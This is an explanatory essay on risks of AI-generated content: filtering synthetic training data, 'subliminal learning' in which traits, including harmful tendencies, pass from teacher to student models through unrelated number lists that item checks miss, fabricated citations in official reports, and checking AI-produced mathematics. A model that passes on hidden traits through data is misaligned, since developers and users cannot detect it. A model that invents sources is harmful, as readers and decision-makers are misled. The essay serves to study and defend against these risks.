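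If the retailer adds the original 1,000 emails to every new training set, the two about recalls can't disappear. Several replies to the 2024 result follow this idea. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews work showing that errors stay bounded if developers add to the data instead of replacing it, and that mixing in real data makes repeated training more stable. It also cites a 2025 finding that even a small share of generated data can harm a model. Keeping real data therefore prevents the worst outcome but doesn't guarantee that adding generated data will help.

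The 2024 result is a poor guide to how models are trained today, because developers rarely replace all their real data with raw outputs and usually filter what a model generates before training on it.

### When filtering helps

Yi and colleagues studied filtering in linear regression, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. Suppose the retailer wants to estimate how much postage rises with weight. The true figure is θ* pounds per kilogram, and the cost y of a parcel weighing x kilograms is

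y = x × θ* + random noise

The retailer estimates θ* from some real parcels, then uses the estimate to generate costs for imaginary ones. A checker believes that the figure is θ_c, and accepts a generated cost if

|y − x × θ_c| ≤ r × |x| + σ_c

where r sets how strict the checker is and σ_c allows for noise. The retailer then makes a new estimate from the accepted parcels alone. For a single figure like this one, the average squared errors of the old and new estimates, divided by the variance of the noise, are roughly

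old error = 1/μ²

new error = a/n₁ + a²/μ² + b²

Here μ² grows with the amount of real data, n₁ is the number of accepted parcels, a is between 0 and 1 and is smaller if the checker removes more of the random error, and b reflects the checker's bias. The full formula has another term that vanishes if the checker is unbiased.

With μ² = 100, the old error is 0.01. If the checker is unbiased and a is 0.5, 1,000 accepted parcels reduce the error to 0.0005 + 0.0025 = 0.003. Training on filtered data is worthwhile here once about 67 parcels are accepted. But if b is 0.1, the bias alone contributes 0.01, which equals the old error. More generated parcels wouldn't reduce that contribution, because n₁ affects only the first term.

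If the retailer repeats the process, its estimate moves towards the checker's belief. After k rounds, the average squared distance between the estimate θ̂ₖ and θ_c is at most

ρ^(2k) × (average squared distance at the start) + σ² × Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / n_j

where ρ is below 1, σ² is the variance of the noise, n_j is the number of parcels accepted in round j, and the sum runs from j = 0 to k − 1. The first part shrinks with every round, and the second disappears if the number of accepted parcels keeps growing. A stricter checker makes the estimate move faster but doesn't change where it ends up.

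Suppose the true figure is £2.00, the retailer's first estimate is £1.50, and the checker puts it at £2.20. Ignoring noise, suppose also that each round moves the estimate a fifth of the way to £2.20. After six rounds the estimate is £2.02, only 2p from the true figure, so a retailer that judged the process by those rounds would have no reason to stop. But the estimate then rises to £2.12 after ten rounds and £2.19 after 20.

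The improvement comes from information in the checker. Yi and colleagues trained a small image generator on 500 real pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the 10% of its own outputs that a checker rated most realistic. The checker had been trained on 60,000 real pictures, so the generator benefited from them indirectly. Its score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on the 60,000 pictures. With weaker checkers, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

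Yi and colleagues also had a small language model write news summaries and, in each round, retrained it on the best eighth of them. Its summaries improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while a version retrained without filtering hardly changed. The checker compared each summary with one written by a person, which the retailer couldn't do for new emails.

#### Why a stricter filter can be worse

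*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) assumes a perfect checker, which accepts answers within a tolerance δ of the truth. Even then, a stricter filter doesn't always produce a better model.

One reason is that a strict filter may accept only easy questions. If the retailer's estimate is £1.50 per kilogram instead of £2.00, its answer for a 1 kg parcel is 50p too low. If its answers hardly vary and δ is 10p, only answers for parcels lighter than 200 g will pass. The model already does well on these, so it has little to learn from them. But if each answer also varies randomly by a pound or so, some answers for heavy parcels will be within 10p of the correct answer, some above it and some below.

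Let the random variation have standard deviation τ. The model has d figures to estimate, n real examples and m generated ones. If the variation is larger than both the tolerance and the model's typical error, and enough answers pass, the error after retraining is, up to constant factors,

(d/n) × (δ/τ)⁴ + d × δ × τ / m

The first part is the error inherited from the original model. It drops by a factor of about 16 when the tolerance is half the variation. Without any filtering, the error would be about d/n + d × τ²/m, which is worse than not retraining. If the answers vary less than the tolerance, and the tolerance is smaller than the model's typical error, the inherited error stays around d/n however many answers the model generates.

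The other reason applies if retraining updates only s of the d figures and leaves the rest frozen, as many cheaper training methods do. The part of the error that comes from random variation is then about

s × δ × τ / m + s × τ × (d − s) / (m × n × δ)

Tightening the filter reduces the first term but increases the second, because fewer answers remain to average out the errors in the frozen figures. The two terms balance when δ is about √((d − s)/n).

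With a perfect checker, repeated rounds lead towards the truth. If δ is small enough compared with τ, each round multiplies the inherited error by at most 2(δ/τ)⁴/9, though some sampling error remains.

Sheen and Zhou also tested this on real data, using a model that predicts how similar people will judge two sentences to be. They tried 11 tolerances, and one in the middle gave the lowest error, whether they retrained all of the model's parameters or only half. The human scores they used as the truth were noisy, which might have contributed to this result.

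All of these formulas concern linear regression, so the retailer can't use them to set a threshold for emails. But it can easily check whether its filter favours easy questions. Suppose 10% of the generated replies concern warranty disputes, and the filter accepts 30% of these but 90% of the others. Disputes would then make up only 3.6% of the training set. Even if every accepted reply were correct, the new model would train on too few of the hardest cases.

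### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter can also miss something that affects the whole set. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment and their own version of it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. Next they fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, in some cases it answers cats far more often than before the fine-tuning.

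Cloud and colleagues also ran the experiment with computer code and written reasoning instead of numbers, and with traits that included a tendency towards harmful behaviour. They trained a control student on data from a teacher without the trait, to separate the effect of the teacher's trait from the effect of training on numbers.

They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but less consistently in openly available ones. Nobody can now repeat the OpenAI experiments exactly. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that the fine-tuning service those experiments relied on is no longer available.

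#### When the trait passes on

Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 number lists each, using LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's *rank* determines how much it can learn. These are the results for a teacher that loved wolves, with Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student:

| Rank of the add-on | Answers naming a wolf, same system prompt as in training | Answers naming a wolf, no system prompt |
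|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

Before training, the model named a wolf 8.9% of the time. The system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation, told the model only that it was Qwen, a helpful assistant. Removing that sentence eliminated most of the effect. For the animals tested, the effect also vanished when the researchers trained the whole model instead of a LoRA add-on. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of the training method. That may be so, but many developers use LoRA and keep the same system prompt in training and in live use, the conditions under which the effect was strong.

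Useful skills can also transfer this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that could count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy answered 11,000 unrelated prompts. A student model trained on the answers reached about 44% at counting letters, while a control student scored 26.6%. When the researchers restricted training to one part of the model, the student reached 59.8%.

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally passed from teacher to student only if both came from the same base model. Their mathematical explanation is that when the two start from the same weights, learning to imitate the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights in a way that also makes it more like the teacher in other respects. *Beyond Owls* supports this condition. A student from a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5% after training on the teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on the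 control's, though it could learn to count letters when taught directly.

Later studies have found exceptions to this condition. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in their starting weights, training text, size or architecture. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites another study in which ordinary text carried a trait between models with different architectures. Using a different base model therefore seems to lower the risk, but a developer can't assume the risk is gone.

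The trait can also persist through more than one round of training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* trained a series of students, each on its predecessor's outputs. If the first student acquired the trait, it faded slowly in later students but didn't disappear.

#### Why item checks miss it

A list such as "412, 533, 654" is a good answer, and nothing in it refers to wolves. Nief and colleagues cite research that found the signal at the few points where a teacher with the trait would choose a different number from one without it. When the researchers excluded those points from training, the effect disappeared.

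Suppose the trait raises the chance of a particular digit from 10% to 12%. Nobody could tell the difference from one list. Across 10,000 digits, the teacher would produce that digit about 1,200 times instead of 1,000, which is far more than chance would explain. To notice this, a checker would need a comparison set from the same model without the trait and need to know which digit to count. Reading every list carefully wouldn't reveal the trait, just as checking whether a briefing's claims are true doesn't reveal whether they are confidential.

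### An admission procedure

No study has tested a complete procedure for admitting generated data, but the results above suggest one for the retailer's 10,000 replies. The team that assembles the training set should run it.

The retailer starts with a source record for each reply. Besides the usual details of origin, Chang and Zhu recommend recording the temperature setting, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and whether the item has been filtered. The record should also show whether staff wrote, edited, or only approved the reply. Replies that staff only approved should be marked "suitable to send to this customer", not just "approved". If the retailer buys more examples, it should ask the seller which models generated or rewrote them.

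A reviewer should next check whether each reply would be right for anyone who asked the same question. The reply about the lamp fails this test, so the reviewer changes "about a month" to "28 days". A program can compare every time limit and price in the archive with the retailer's current policy. People can then read a random sample of the rest, plus every reply about safety or refunds.

The set-level tests compare the archive with the help desk's real inbox. If one email in 200 is about a recall, 10,000 replies should include about 50, so finding none clearly indicates a gap. The retailer can fill it with replies its staff wrote. It should also compare the mix of questions before and after filtering, and look for near-duplicates, since 3,000 versions of "your parcel is on its way" add little. It also needs to set aside some real emails for testing. Chang and Zhu keep everything generated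 from the same starting scenario on the same side of the split between training and test data, because otherwise a model could do well on the test by memorizing a similar example from training.

#### A trial training run

Suppose the help desk's system prompt told its model to recommend the retailer's own brand, and the retailer doesn't want the new model to do this. It deletes every reply that mentions the brand, but subliminal learning suggests that this might not be enough. It can train three trial models:

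| Trial model | Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Replies written by staff | Baseline |
| B | The same, plus the generated replies | Comparing B with A shows whether the generated replies help |
| C | The same as A, plus replies to the same emails from the same model without the brand instruction | Comparing B with C shows whether the instruction left a trace |

The retailer tests A and B on the real emails it set aside and separates the results for rare topics such as recalls. It also asks B and C 1,000 questions each about which product to buy. If B recommends the own brand in 15% of its answers and C in 10%, the difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 8. With only 100 questions each, the interval would be about −4 to 14, so the retailer couldn't tell whether the instruction had any effect.

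A trial can use fewer examples to save money, but it should use the same base model, training method and system prompt as the final version. In *Beyond Owls*, a trial on Nemotron would have suggested the data was harmless, but a Qwen student learned from it. A small trial could still miss a trait that needs more data to appear, so the retailer should repeat the brand questions on the finished model.

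Passing a trial clears only the set of replies that the retailer tested, so next year's replies will need their own trial. Nief and colleagues found that generating a new dataset from the same teacher changed the strength of the effect much more than repeating the training on the same dataset did.

#### Finding affected models later

The retailer may discover a problem after the new model is in use, perhaps that the help desk's model had been quoting an old delivery charge. To find out what this affects, Chang and Zhu suggest preserving a chain of records:

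source → item → manifest → training run → behaviour

A *manifest* is a fixed list of the items in one version of a training set. The retailer can search for replies that mention the charge, find the manifests that include them, then find the training runs that used those manifests and the models they produced. Deleting the replies from the archive wouldn't correct a model that has already learned from them. If anyone has used that model's outputs to train another one, the search has to continue, because traits can last through several generations of models.

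The chain shows which models might be affected, but not whether the old replies caused a particular wrong answer. If a model quotes the wrong charge, the retailer can train another copy without those replies and check whether it makes the same mistake.

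## Using generated text as a cited fact

False statements can also spread without any model training on them, because people copy sentences from one another and cite the copies. Suppose a volunteer on a school's parents' committee asks a language model for notes on traffic fumes. The notes include the unsourced sentence "A hedge along the fence cuts pollution in a playground by 40%". She uses the notes to start a conversation with the head teacher, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the true figure is 40% or 10%.

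A few months later, she pastes the notes into the school's web page about its new hedge. A council officer cites the page in a report on air quality near schools. Then a head teacher in another town asks an AI search tool whether hedges work. The tool repeats the figure and links to the council's report. The head teacher has to decide whether to plant a hedge or move his playground away from the road.

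| Where the sentence appears | What a reader is likely to assume | What anyone has checked |
|---|---|---|
| Private notes | It is a starting point | Nothing |
| School web page | The school measured the drop or read a study | The spelling and layout |
| Council report | Council staff verified the figure | That the web page contains it |
| Search answer | The council established the figure | Nothing further |

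Nobody in this chain lied. The council officer's footnote is accurate, because the page does contain the figure, but that is all he checked. The sentence also became more convincing, since people trust a council report more than a volunteer's notes.

### Invented sources in official documents

In December 2024, the Australian government hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed a reference to a book he had never heard of, credited to a colleague. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media (Associated Press, 2025).

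Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that it received a journalist's enquiry on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. The enquiry listed two books whose supposed author had confirmed that they did not exist, and a journal article that apparently didn't exist either. Another article was real, but the report gave the wrong title. According to the enquiry, Deloitte had cited it to support a point about modular software design, although the article was about the conditions attached to welfare. The report also contained a made-up quotation attributed to a federal judge. Rudge considered this more serious than the false references because it misstated the law to a government that was relying on the report.

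The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte later acknowledged that it had also used AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Completing a citation, unlike formatting one, means supplying missing facts, which a model can invent.

Deloitte sent corrected documents on 26 September, and the department published them a week later. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Australian Financial Review*) reported that the corrections removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, which the department put at A$97,587.11, or about 22% of the total.

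Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, since the findings could rest on its technical analysis. In that case, the deleted references had never supported the findings. Rudge called such citations "tokens of legitimacy", and a reader who took the long reference list as a sign of careful research was misled.

SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports that South Africa's Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. The news outlet News24 then discovered that some of the draft's sources were fictitious, according to ITWeb (2026). The minister announced the withdrawal on 26 April. He said that at least six of the 67 research papers cited were probably AI inventions that nobody had verified, according to Tech Newsday's *South Africa withdraws AI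 policy draft after fake academic sources discovered* (2026). Cabinet approval did not ensure that officials had checked the sources.

An invented fact can also enter a document without a false reference. In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised a Birmingham safety group on whether to admit supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv to a match at Aston Villa. On 16 October the group decided to exclude them. After public criticism, the group planned to reconsider, and its chair asked the police for information "capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

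In their written report of 24 October, the police stated that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham in November 2023. No such match took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) traced the statement to a Microsoft Copilot search, based on an interview with someone at the force. Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, also found that some material in the police report had bypassed the force's intelligence staff, who should have validated it.

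Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable told members of Parliament on 6 January 2026, "We do not use AI", and later wrote to correct this. Cooke's letter came out on 14 January, almost 12 weeks after the police report and well after the match at Aston Villa. The invented match can't by itself explain the ban, because the group had decided on it eight days before receiving the report. But Cooke assumes that senior officers already had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban.

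The Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) goes further than Cooke did by also attributing some key claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam to a Copilot query. It cites confidential evidence for this. Senior officers then repeated the claims to the safety group and to the committee itself.

### How common false references are

These cases became news because somebody noticed them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many false references there are in research papers, based on 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers. The researchers searched for each title in two large catalogues, then looked for most of the unmatched titles in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail to match, for example because of formatting errors, so the researchers measured the failure rate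 before language models came into wide use and counted only later failures above that rate.

By August 2025, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references in biology preprints to 1.91% in a collection of social science and law preprints. In a sample of peer-reviewed biomedical papers it was 0.27%. If the trends continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 false references in 2025. Most of the affected papers had only a few, mixed in with real ones.

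Peer review removed few of the false references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of those references were still there.

In a *Lancet* study summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Topaz and colleagues identified 4,046 fabricated references among 125.6 million in biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate a much higher number, with about 8,140 added by biomedical journals in August 2025 alone. Part of the difference may come from method, because Zhao and colleagues estimate a total without deciding which references are false. Both studies found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* study, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

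Smaller studies found the same trend. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one false reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 suspicious references in computing-education papers by hand and confirmed that 30 were fabricated. One of these had the title and venue of a real paper but none of its authors, so a search for the title alone would have missed the error.

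All these studies looked for references with invented details. Zhao and colleagues believe writers more often cite a real source for something it doesn't support, which is also harder to detect.

#### Search tools that cite generated pages

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools. They collected the text of 19,154 pages the tools had cited and ran it through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged about 16% of the pages. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

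The true share could be higher. Pangram flagged none of 200 human-written texts as AI-generated, but it missed about 31% of 105 news articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited, about 23% of the cited pages would be AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't test whether the pages were accurate, and a generated page can be correct. But a person who asks one of these tools to confirm something a model wrote may get another model's text.

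### When several sources are really one

The head teacher may feel reassured to find the 40% figure in three places. How much this should reassure him depends on whether the three sources are independent. Suppose a source is four times as likely to contain the figure if it is right as if it is wrong. Each independent source then multiplies the odds that the figure is right by 4. If he starts with even odds, three independent sources give

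1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64

or odds of 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If all three copied one text, he has only that text's evidence, and the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%.

By the acceptance threshold, he could rely on the figure at 64 to 1 if the loss from being wrong were no more than 64 times the gain from being right, but at 4 to 1 only if it were no more than four times the gain.

Even a small chance of copying weakens the evidence a lot. Suppose three sources give the same figure, and each would contain it 80% of the time if it were right and 20% of the time if it were wrong. If the sources are independent, their agreement favors the figure being right by 64 to 1. A 10% chance that all three share one origin lowers this to about 20 to 1, and a 50% chance lowers it to about 6 to 1.

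A copy adds some evidence that a figure is true if the person who made it might have caught a mistake. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the council officer tested the figure, and he would have dropped it if he had found it false. A false figure would then have survived 80% of the time and a true one always, so his report multiplies the odds that the figure is true by 1/0.8, or 1.25, which would raise them from 4:1 to only 5:1.

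If the model was about as likely to write "40%" whether or not it was right, the hedge figure doesn't warrant even the first factor of 4. The odds then stay even, however many people copy the figure.

The citations become fully circular if the volunteer later adds the council report to the school's page as its source, because each document then cites the other and neither contains a measurement.

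Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem in Google Scholar, which has a growing number of entries for works that other papers cite but that don't seem to exist. An author who looks up one of these titles and finds an entry may conclude that the work is real. The researchers' own method accepts a title if Google Scholar shows consistent evidence that several papers have cited it, so it could count an invented title as genuine if enough papers cite it.

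### Before citing a claim

The head teacher should start by tracing the figure to its first source. The search answer leads to the council's report, whose footnote leads to the school's web page, which gives no source for the figure. He could email the school and learn about the volunteer's notes. If he gets no reply, he should treat the figure as having no known origin, since he can't assume a study is behind it.

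He could then look for a measurement. Suppose he finds a reference to a study of roadside hedges. He needs to open the study itself, because a catalogue entry doesn't prove that it exists, and check the title, authors and journal together. Then he should find the passage that supports the claim. If the researchers measured a 15% drop in one pollutant behind a mature hedge, the study is real but doesn't support "40%", and may tell him little about a hedge planted last month.

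To count independent origins, he should ask where each source got its figure. Texts that share unusual wording or a mistake were probably copied from one another. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, suggest giving less weight to checks that share a laboratory, a model or code. It makes sense to give less weight to two pages written by the same model too, even if neither author saw the other page.

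How thoroughly he checks the figure should depend on the decision. If he only wants to suggest hedges as a staff meeting topic, he can say that he has seen the figure but not its source. But suppose planting a hedge means leaving the children beside the road, and he judges that the harm if the figure is wrong would be 30 times the benefit if it is right. By the earlier arithmetic, he would need three independent sources, because two give odds of only 16 to 1.

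Someone responsible for a whole document has time to confirm that every reference exists. The South African draft had six false references among 67. Looking up five at random would have had only a 38% chance of finding a false one, and looking up 20 would have had an 89% chance. Looking up all 67 would take about two and a quarter hours at two minutes each. Reading the sources takes much longer, so the author should start with the ones that would change a recommendation if they were wrong.

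The last step is to record the result. Zong and Zhang propose a ladder of checks, each of which supports a particular statement. Checking one citation supports "I checked this component". Showing whether a finding holds elsewhere requires a test with new evidence. The head teacher might write, "I read pages 4 to 6 of the published version on 7 May. They support a 15% drop in one pollutant behind a mature hedge. I did not check the data." He should also tell the council that its figure has no source, because otherwise the search tool will keep citing it.

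### What disclosure rules leave unchecked

Many publishers ask authors to disclose their use of AI. A reader who knows that a model completed the references has a good reason to look them up, but people often don't disclose this. Allaham and Diakopoulos searched 200 of the flagged pages for a statement about AI use and found none. The EU's labelling rule could change this for some pages, though publishers may leave the label off text that an editor has reviewed.

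A disclosure can also cover the wrong use. According to Deloitte's letter, Deloitte added a statement to the corrected report about the AI tool that supported its technical work. The letter mentions no such statement about the use of AI for citations, which had probably contributed to the errors. An organisation also can't disclose AI use that its leaders don't know about, as the chief constable's evidence to Parliament showed.

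An AI disclosure also doesn't carry over when a claim is copied from one document to another. The council officer could truthfully say he wrote his report without AI, even though the 40% figure came from a model. A content credential on the school's page wouldn't carry over to his report either once he retyped the figure.

Publishers could instead ask authors to quote the source passage that supports each claim their conclusions depend on, and an editor could check a few of these quotes against the sources. This is much easier than determining from a finished text whether its author used AI.

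## Relying on AI-produced research in later decisions

A research decision usually depends on several findings, some of which depend on others, so a mistake can be several steps away from the decision it affects.

Suppose a town's tap water turns brown every August, and an engineer at the water department uses an AI system to investigate why. The system analyses complaints, proposes causes, and suggests that flushing the pipes each June would prevent the problem. Nobody has checked the suggestion, but so far it is only one line in a list headed "ideas", where, according to Celik and Al-Hashimi, it does no harm.

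The department takes on verification debt when the finance officer puts the cost of flushing into next year's budget, or when the engineer stops looking into new pipes because flushing will be cheaper. Celik and Al-Hashimi add that people can mistake familiarity with a line of reasoning for understanding it. After six meetings, flushing may seem like an established remedy only because it has been on every agenda.

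### A map of what depends on what

Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that a research team keep a shared map of questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes. Arrows show how the entries are related. For example, a source may support or contradict a claim, and an assumption may underpin one. The map also shows who proposed each entry and whether anyone has checked it. A *decision gate* stands before any step with serious consequences. Here is a small map for the water department, with the gate at the signing of a £300,000 contract:

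| Entry | Content | Proposed by | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Why does the water turn brown every August? | Engineer | Open |
| Source | Laboratory report on ten samples | Laboratory | Engineer has read it |
| Assumption | Water use in the affected streets peaks in August | AI system | Checked against meter readings |
| Claim 1 | Fast summer flow stirs up rust in the pipes | Engineer | Checked; rests on the source and the assumption |
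| Claim 2 | Flushing the pipes each June would prevent this | AI system | Unchecked; rests on claim 1 |
| Test | Flush half the affected streets and compare them with the rest | Engineer | Planned for June |
| Outcome | Flush the whole town every year | Engineer | Waiting at the gate |

The gate stays closed until the test is finished, unless an accountable person signs to accept the risk. If the flushed streets turn just as brown as the others, claim 2 and the outcome go back for review, but claim 1 may still be right. If the assumption is false, everything below it in the table needs review.

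This map is a simple chain. In a *tree*, one question leads to competing explanations, and a bad assumption may affect only one of them. In a *mesh*, claims share evidence, so one correction can mean that several claims need review. Celik and Al-Hashimi are most wary of the *ring*, in which claims support one another in a circle, as the school's web page and the council's report on hedges would if each cited the other.

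Some entries will be outside the engineer's expertise. For example, a chemist should determine whether brown water is safe to drink, and the gate should stay closed until they have.

Nobody has tested this proposal in a trial. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest comparing AI-assisted research with and without a map, to find out whether the map helps teams catch more serious errors and how long it takes to maintain. They also warn that a polished diagram can make a weak argument look authoritative, and that a recorded check may have been superficial.

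### Ten claims at 95%

Suppose the case for the contract rests on ten claims, each of which is 95% likely to be true. If they are independent and the plan needs all ten, the chance that they all hold is

0.95^10 = 0.60

A plan with a 60% chance of being right is worth acting on only if the possible loss is at most about 1.5 times the gain. For the whole case to be 95% likely, each claim would have to be about 99.5% likely.

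The claims may not be independent. If the AI system misread one spreadsheet and several claims came from it, those claims would tend to be false together. The chance that all ten hold could then be as high as 0.95, compared with only 0.50 if no two could be false at once.

The structure of the argument also matters. If the ten claims form two separate arguments of five, either of which would justify the contract by itself, then each argument holds with probability 0.77, and at least one holds with probability 0.95. A list of the claims doesn't show whether the contract depends on all ten or on either set of five, so it helps to draw arrows from each claim to the conclusion it supports.

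### Which claims to check first

To rank the claims, the department can ask of each one what it would do differently if it knew the claim was false, and how much worse off it would be if it went ahead without knowing. Multiplying that loss by the chance that the claim is false gives the expected loss. With invented figures:

| Claim | Chance it is false | Loss if false | Expected loss | Cost of a check | Expected loss per £1 of checking |
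|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flushing prevents brown water | 20% | £300,000 | £60,000 | £8,000 | £7.50 |
| Brown water is safe to drink | 1% | £4 million | £40,000 | £1,000 | £40 |
| Old valves can withstand flushing | 10% | £80,000 | £8,000 | £4,000 | £2 |
| The contractor's price is the lowest | 25% | £20,000 | £5,000 | £500 | £10 |
| Complaints have risen 40% since 2020 | 30% | £0 | £0 | £300 | £0 |

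The department needn't check the claim about complaints, even though it is the most likely to be false, because it would flush the pipes whether complaints rose by 40% or 25%. It should first check the claim least likely to be false, because that claim is easy to check and the department would have to warn residents at once if it were wrong. The other three checks are also worth doing, assuming they are reliable, because the losses they could prevent outweigh the effort.

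The table can understate how much an assumption matters. It doesn't list the assumption about summer water use, but the claim about flushing depends on it, so an error in that assumption could waste the same £300,000.

Zong and Zhang propose a similar ranking for deciding who should check which published claims:

priority ∝ fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × marginal gain / expected cost

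Fit is the checker's competence for the task, and neglectedness is higher for claims that few people have examined. Marginal gain is how much a check of a given depth would add, so it is higher for a first attempt to reproduce a result than for another summary of it. Because the terms are multiplied, a check by someone with no relevant competence scores zero, however important the claim is. The formula is illustrative, and Zong and Zhang say pilot projects would have to estimate its terms.

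### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. None had been peer-reviewed. Xie (2026) notes in *What the Machine Invented* that the repository's own catalogue of computer-checked proofs lists their review status as "unchecked".

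The manuscripts were at different stages of checking. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative told Retraction Watch OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification. The two figures may measure different things.

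A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify some assumptions and dependencies, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

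These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but this figure is not an error rate, because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal check in Lean.

On 29 November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cited The Conversation's report that further manuscripts had needed corrections for faults that invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about proofs without a Lean check. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help readers judge how selective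 the release was.

OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data, which makes clear that they are provisional. A mathematician can read one for ideas without checking it, but would need to check any result used to prove a theorem.

OpenAI handled its next results differently. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in physics, is mathematically sound. But it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). This prevents outsiders from building on the details of the proof, but also from finding any mistakes in it.

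### What a Lean proof settles

If Lean accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement, given the definitions and axioms it uses. For a long argument, this is far stronger evidence than a reader's opinion. But someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim.

One OpenAI manuscript, HyperbolicObstruction, requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, which is a shape built from points, lines and triangles. Its Lean version leaves out the two-dimensional requirement, as the project's own documentation notes (*LeanReviewBench* (2026)). Leaving out a condition like this is harmless if the theorem is about all objects of a kind, but not if it claims that such an object exists. For example, a theorem about all triangles also covers right-angled ones, but proving that some triangle has a property doesn't show that any right-angled triangle has it.

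A Lean proof can also establish the right theorem with a different argument from the written proof. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written proof, though Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, Hindustan Times reports.

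The Lean proof may therefore be enough for someone who only needs the theorem, but anyone who borrows a technique from the paper needs a separate check of it, because the computer may never have checked that technique.

*Paper2Lean* (2026) gives another reason to keep checking a file after it compiles. It describes a system that translated 20 research papers on mathematical optimisation into Lean. All 20 projects compiled with no placeholders for missing proofs, but the researchers still corrected them by hand before release.

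Lean also doesn't check whether a paper credits earlier work. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* objected that two earlier OpenAI results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Checking that every listed reference exists would not have revealed this.

#### Building on one lemma

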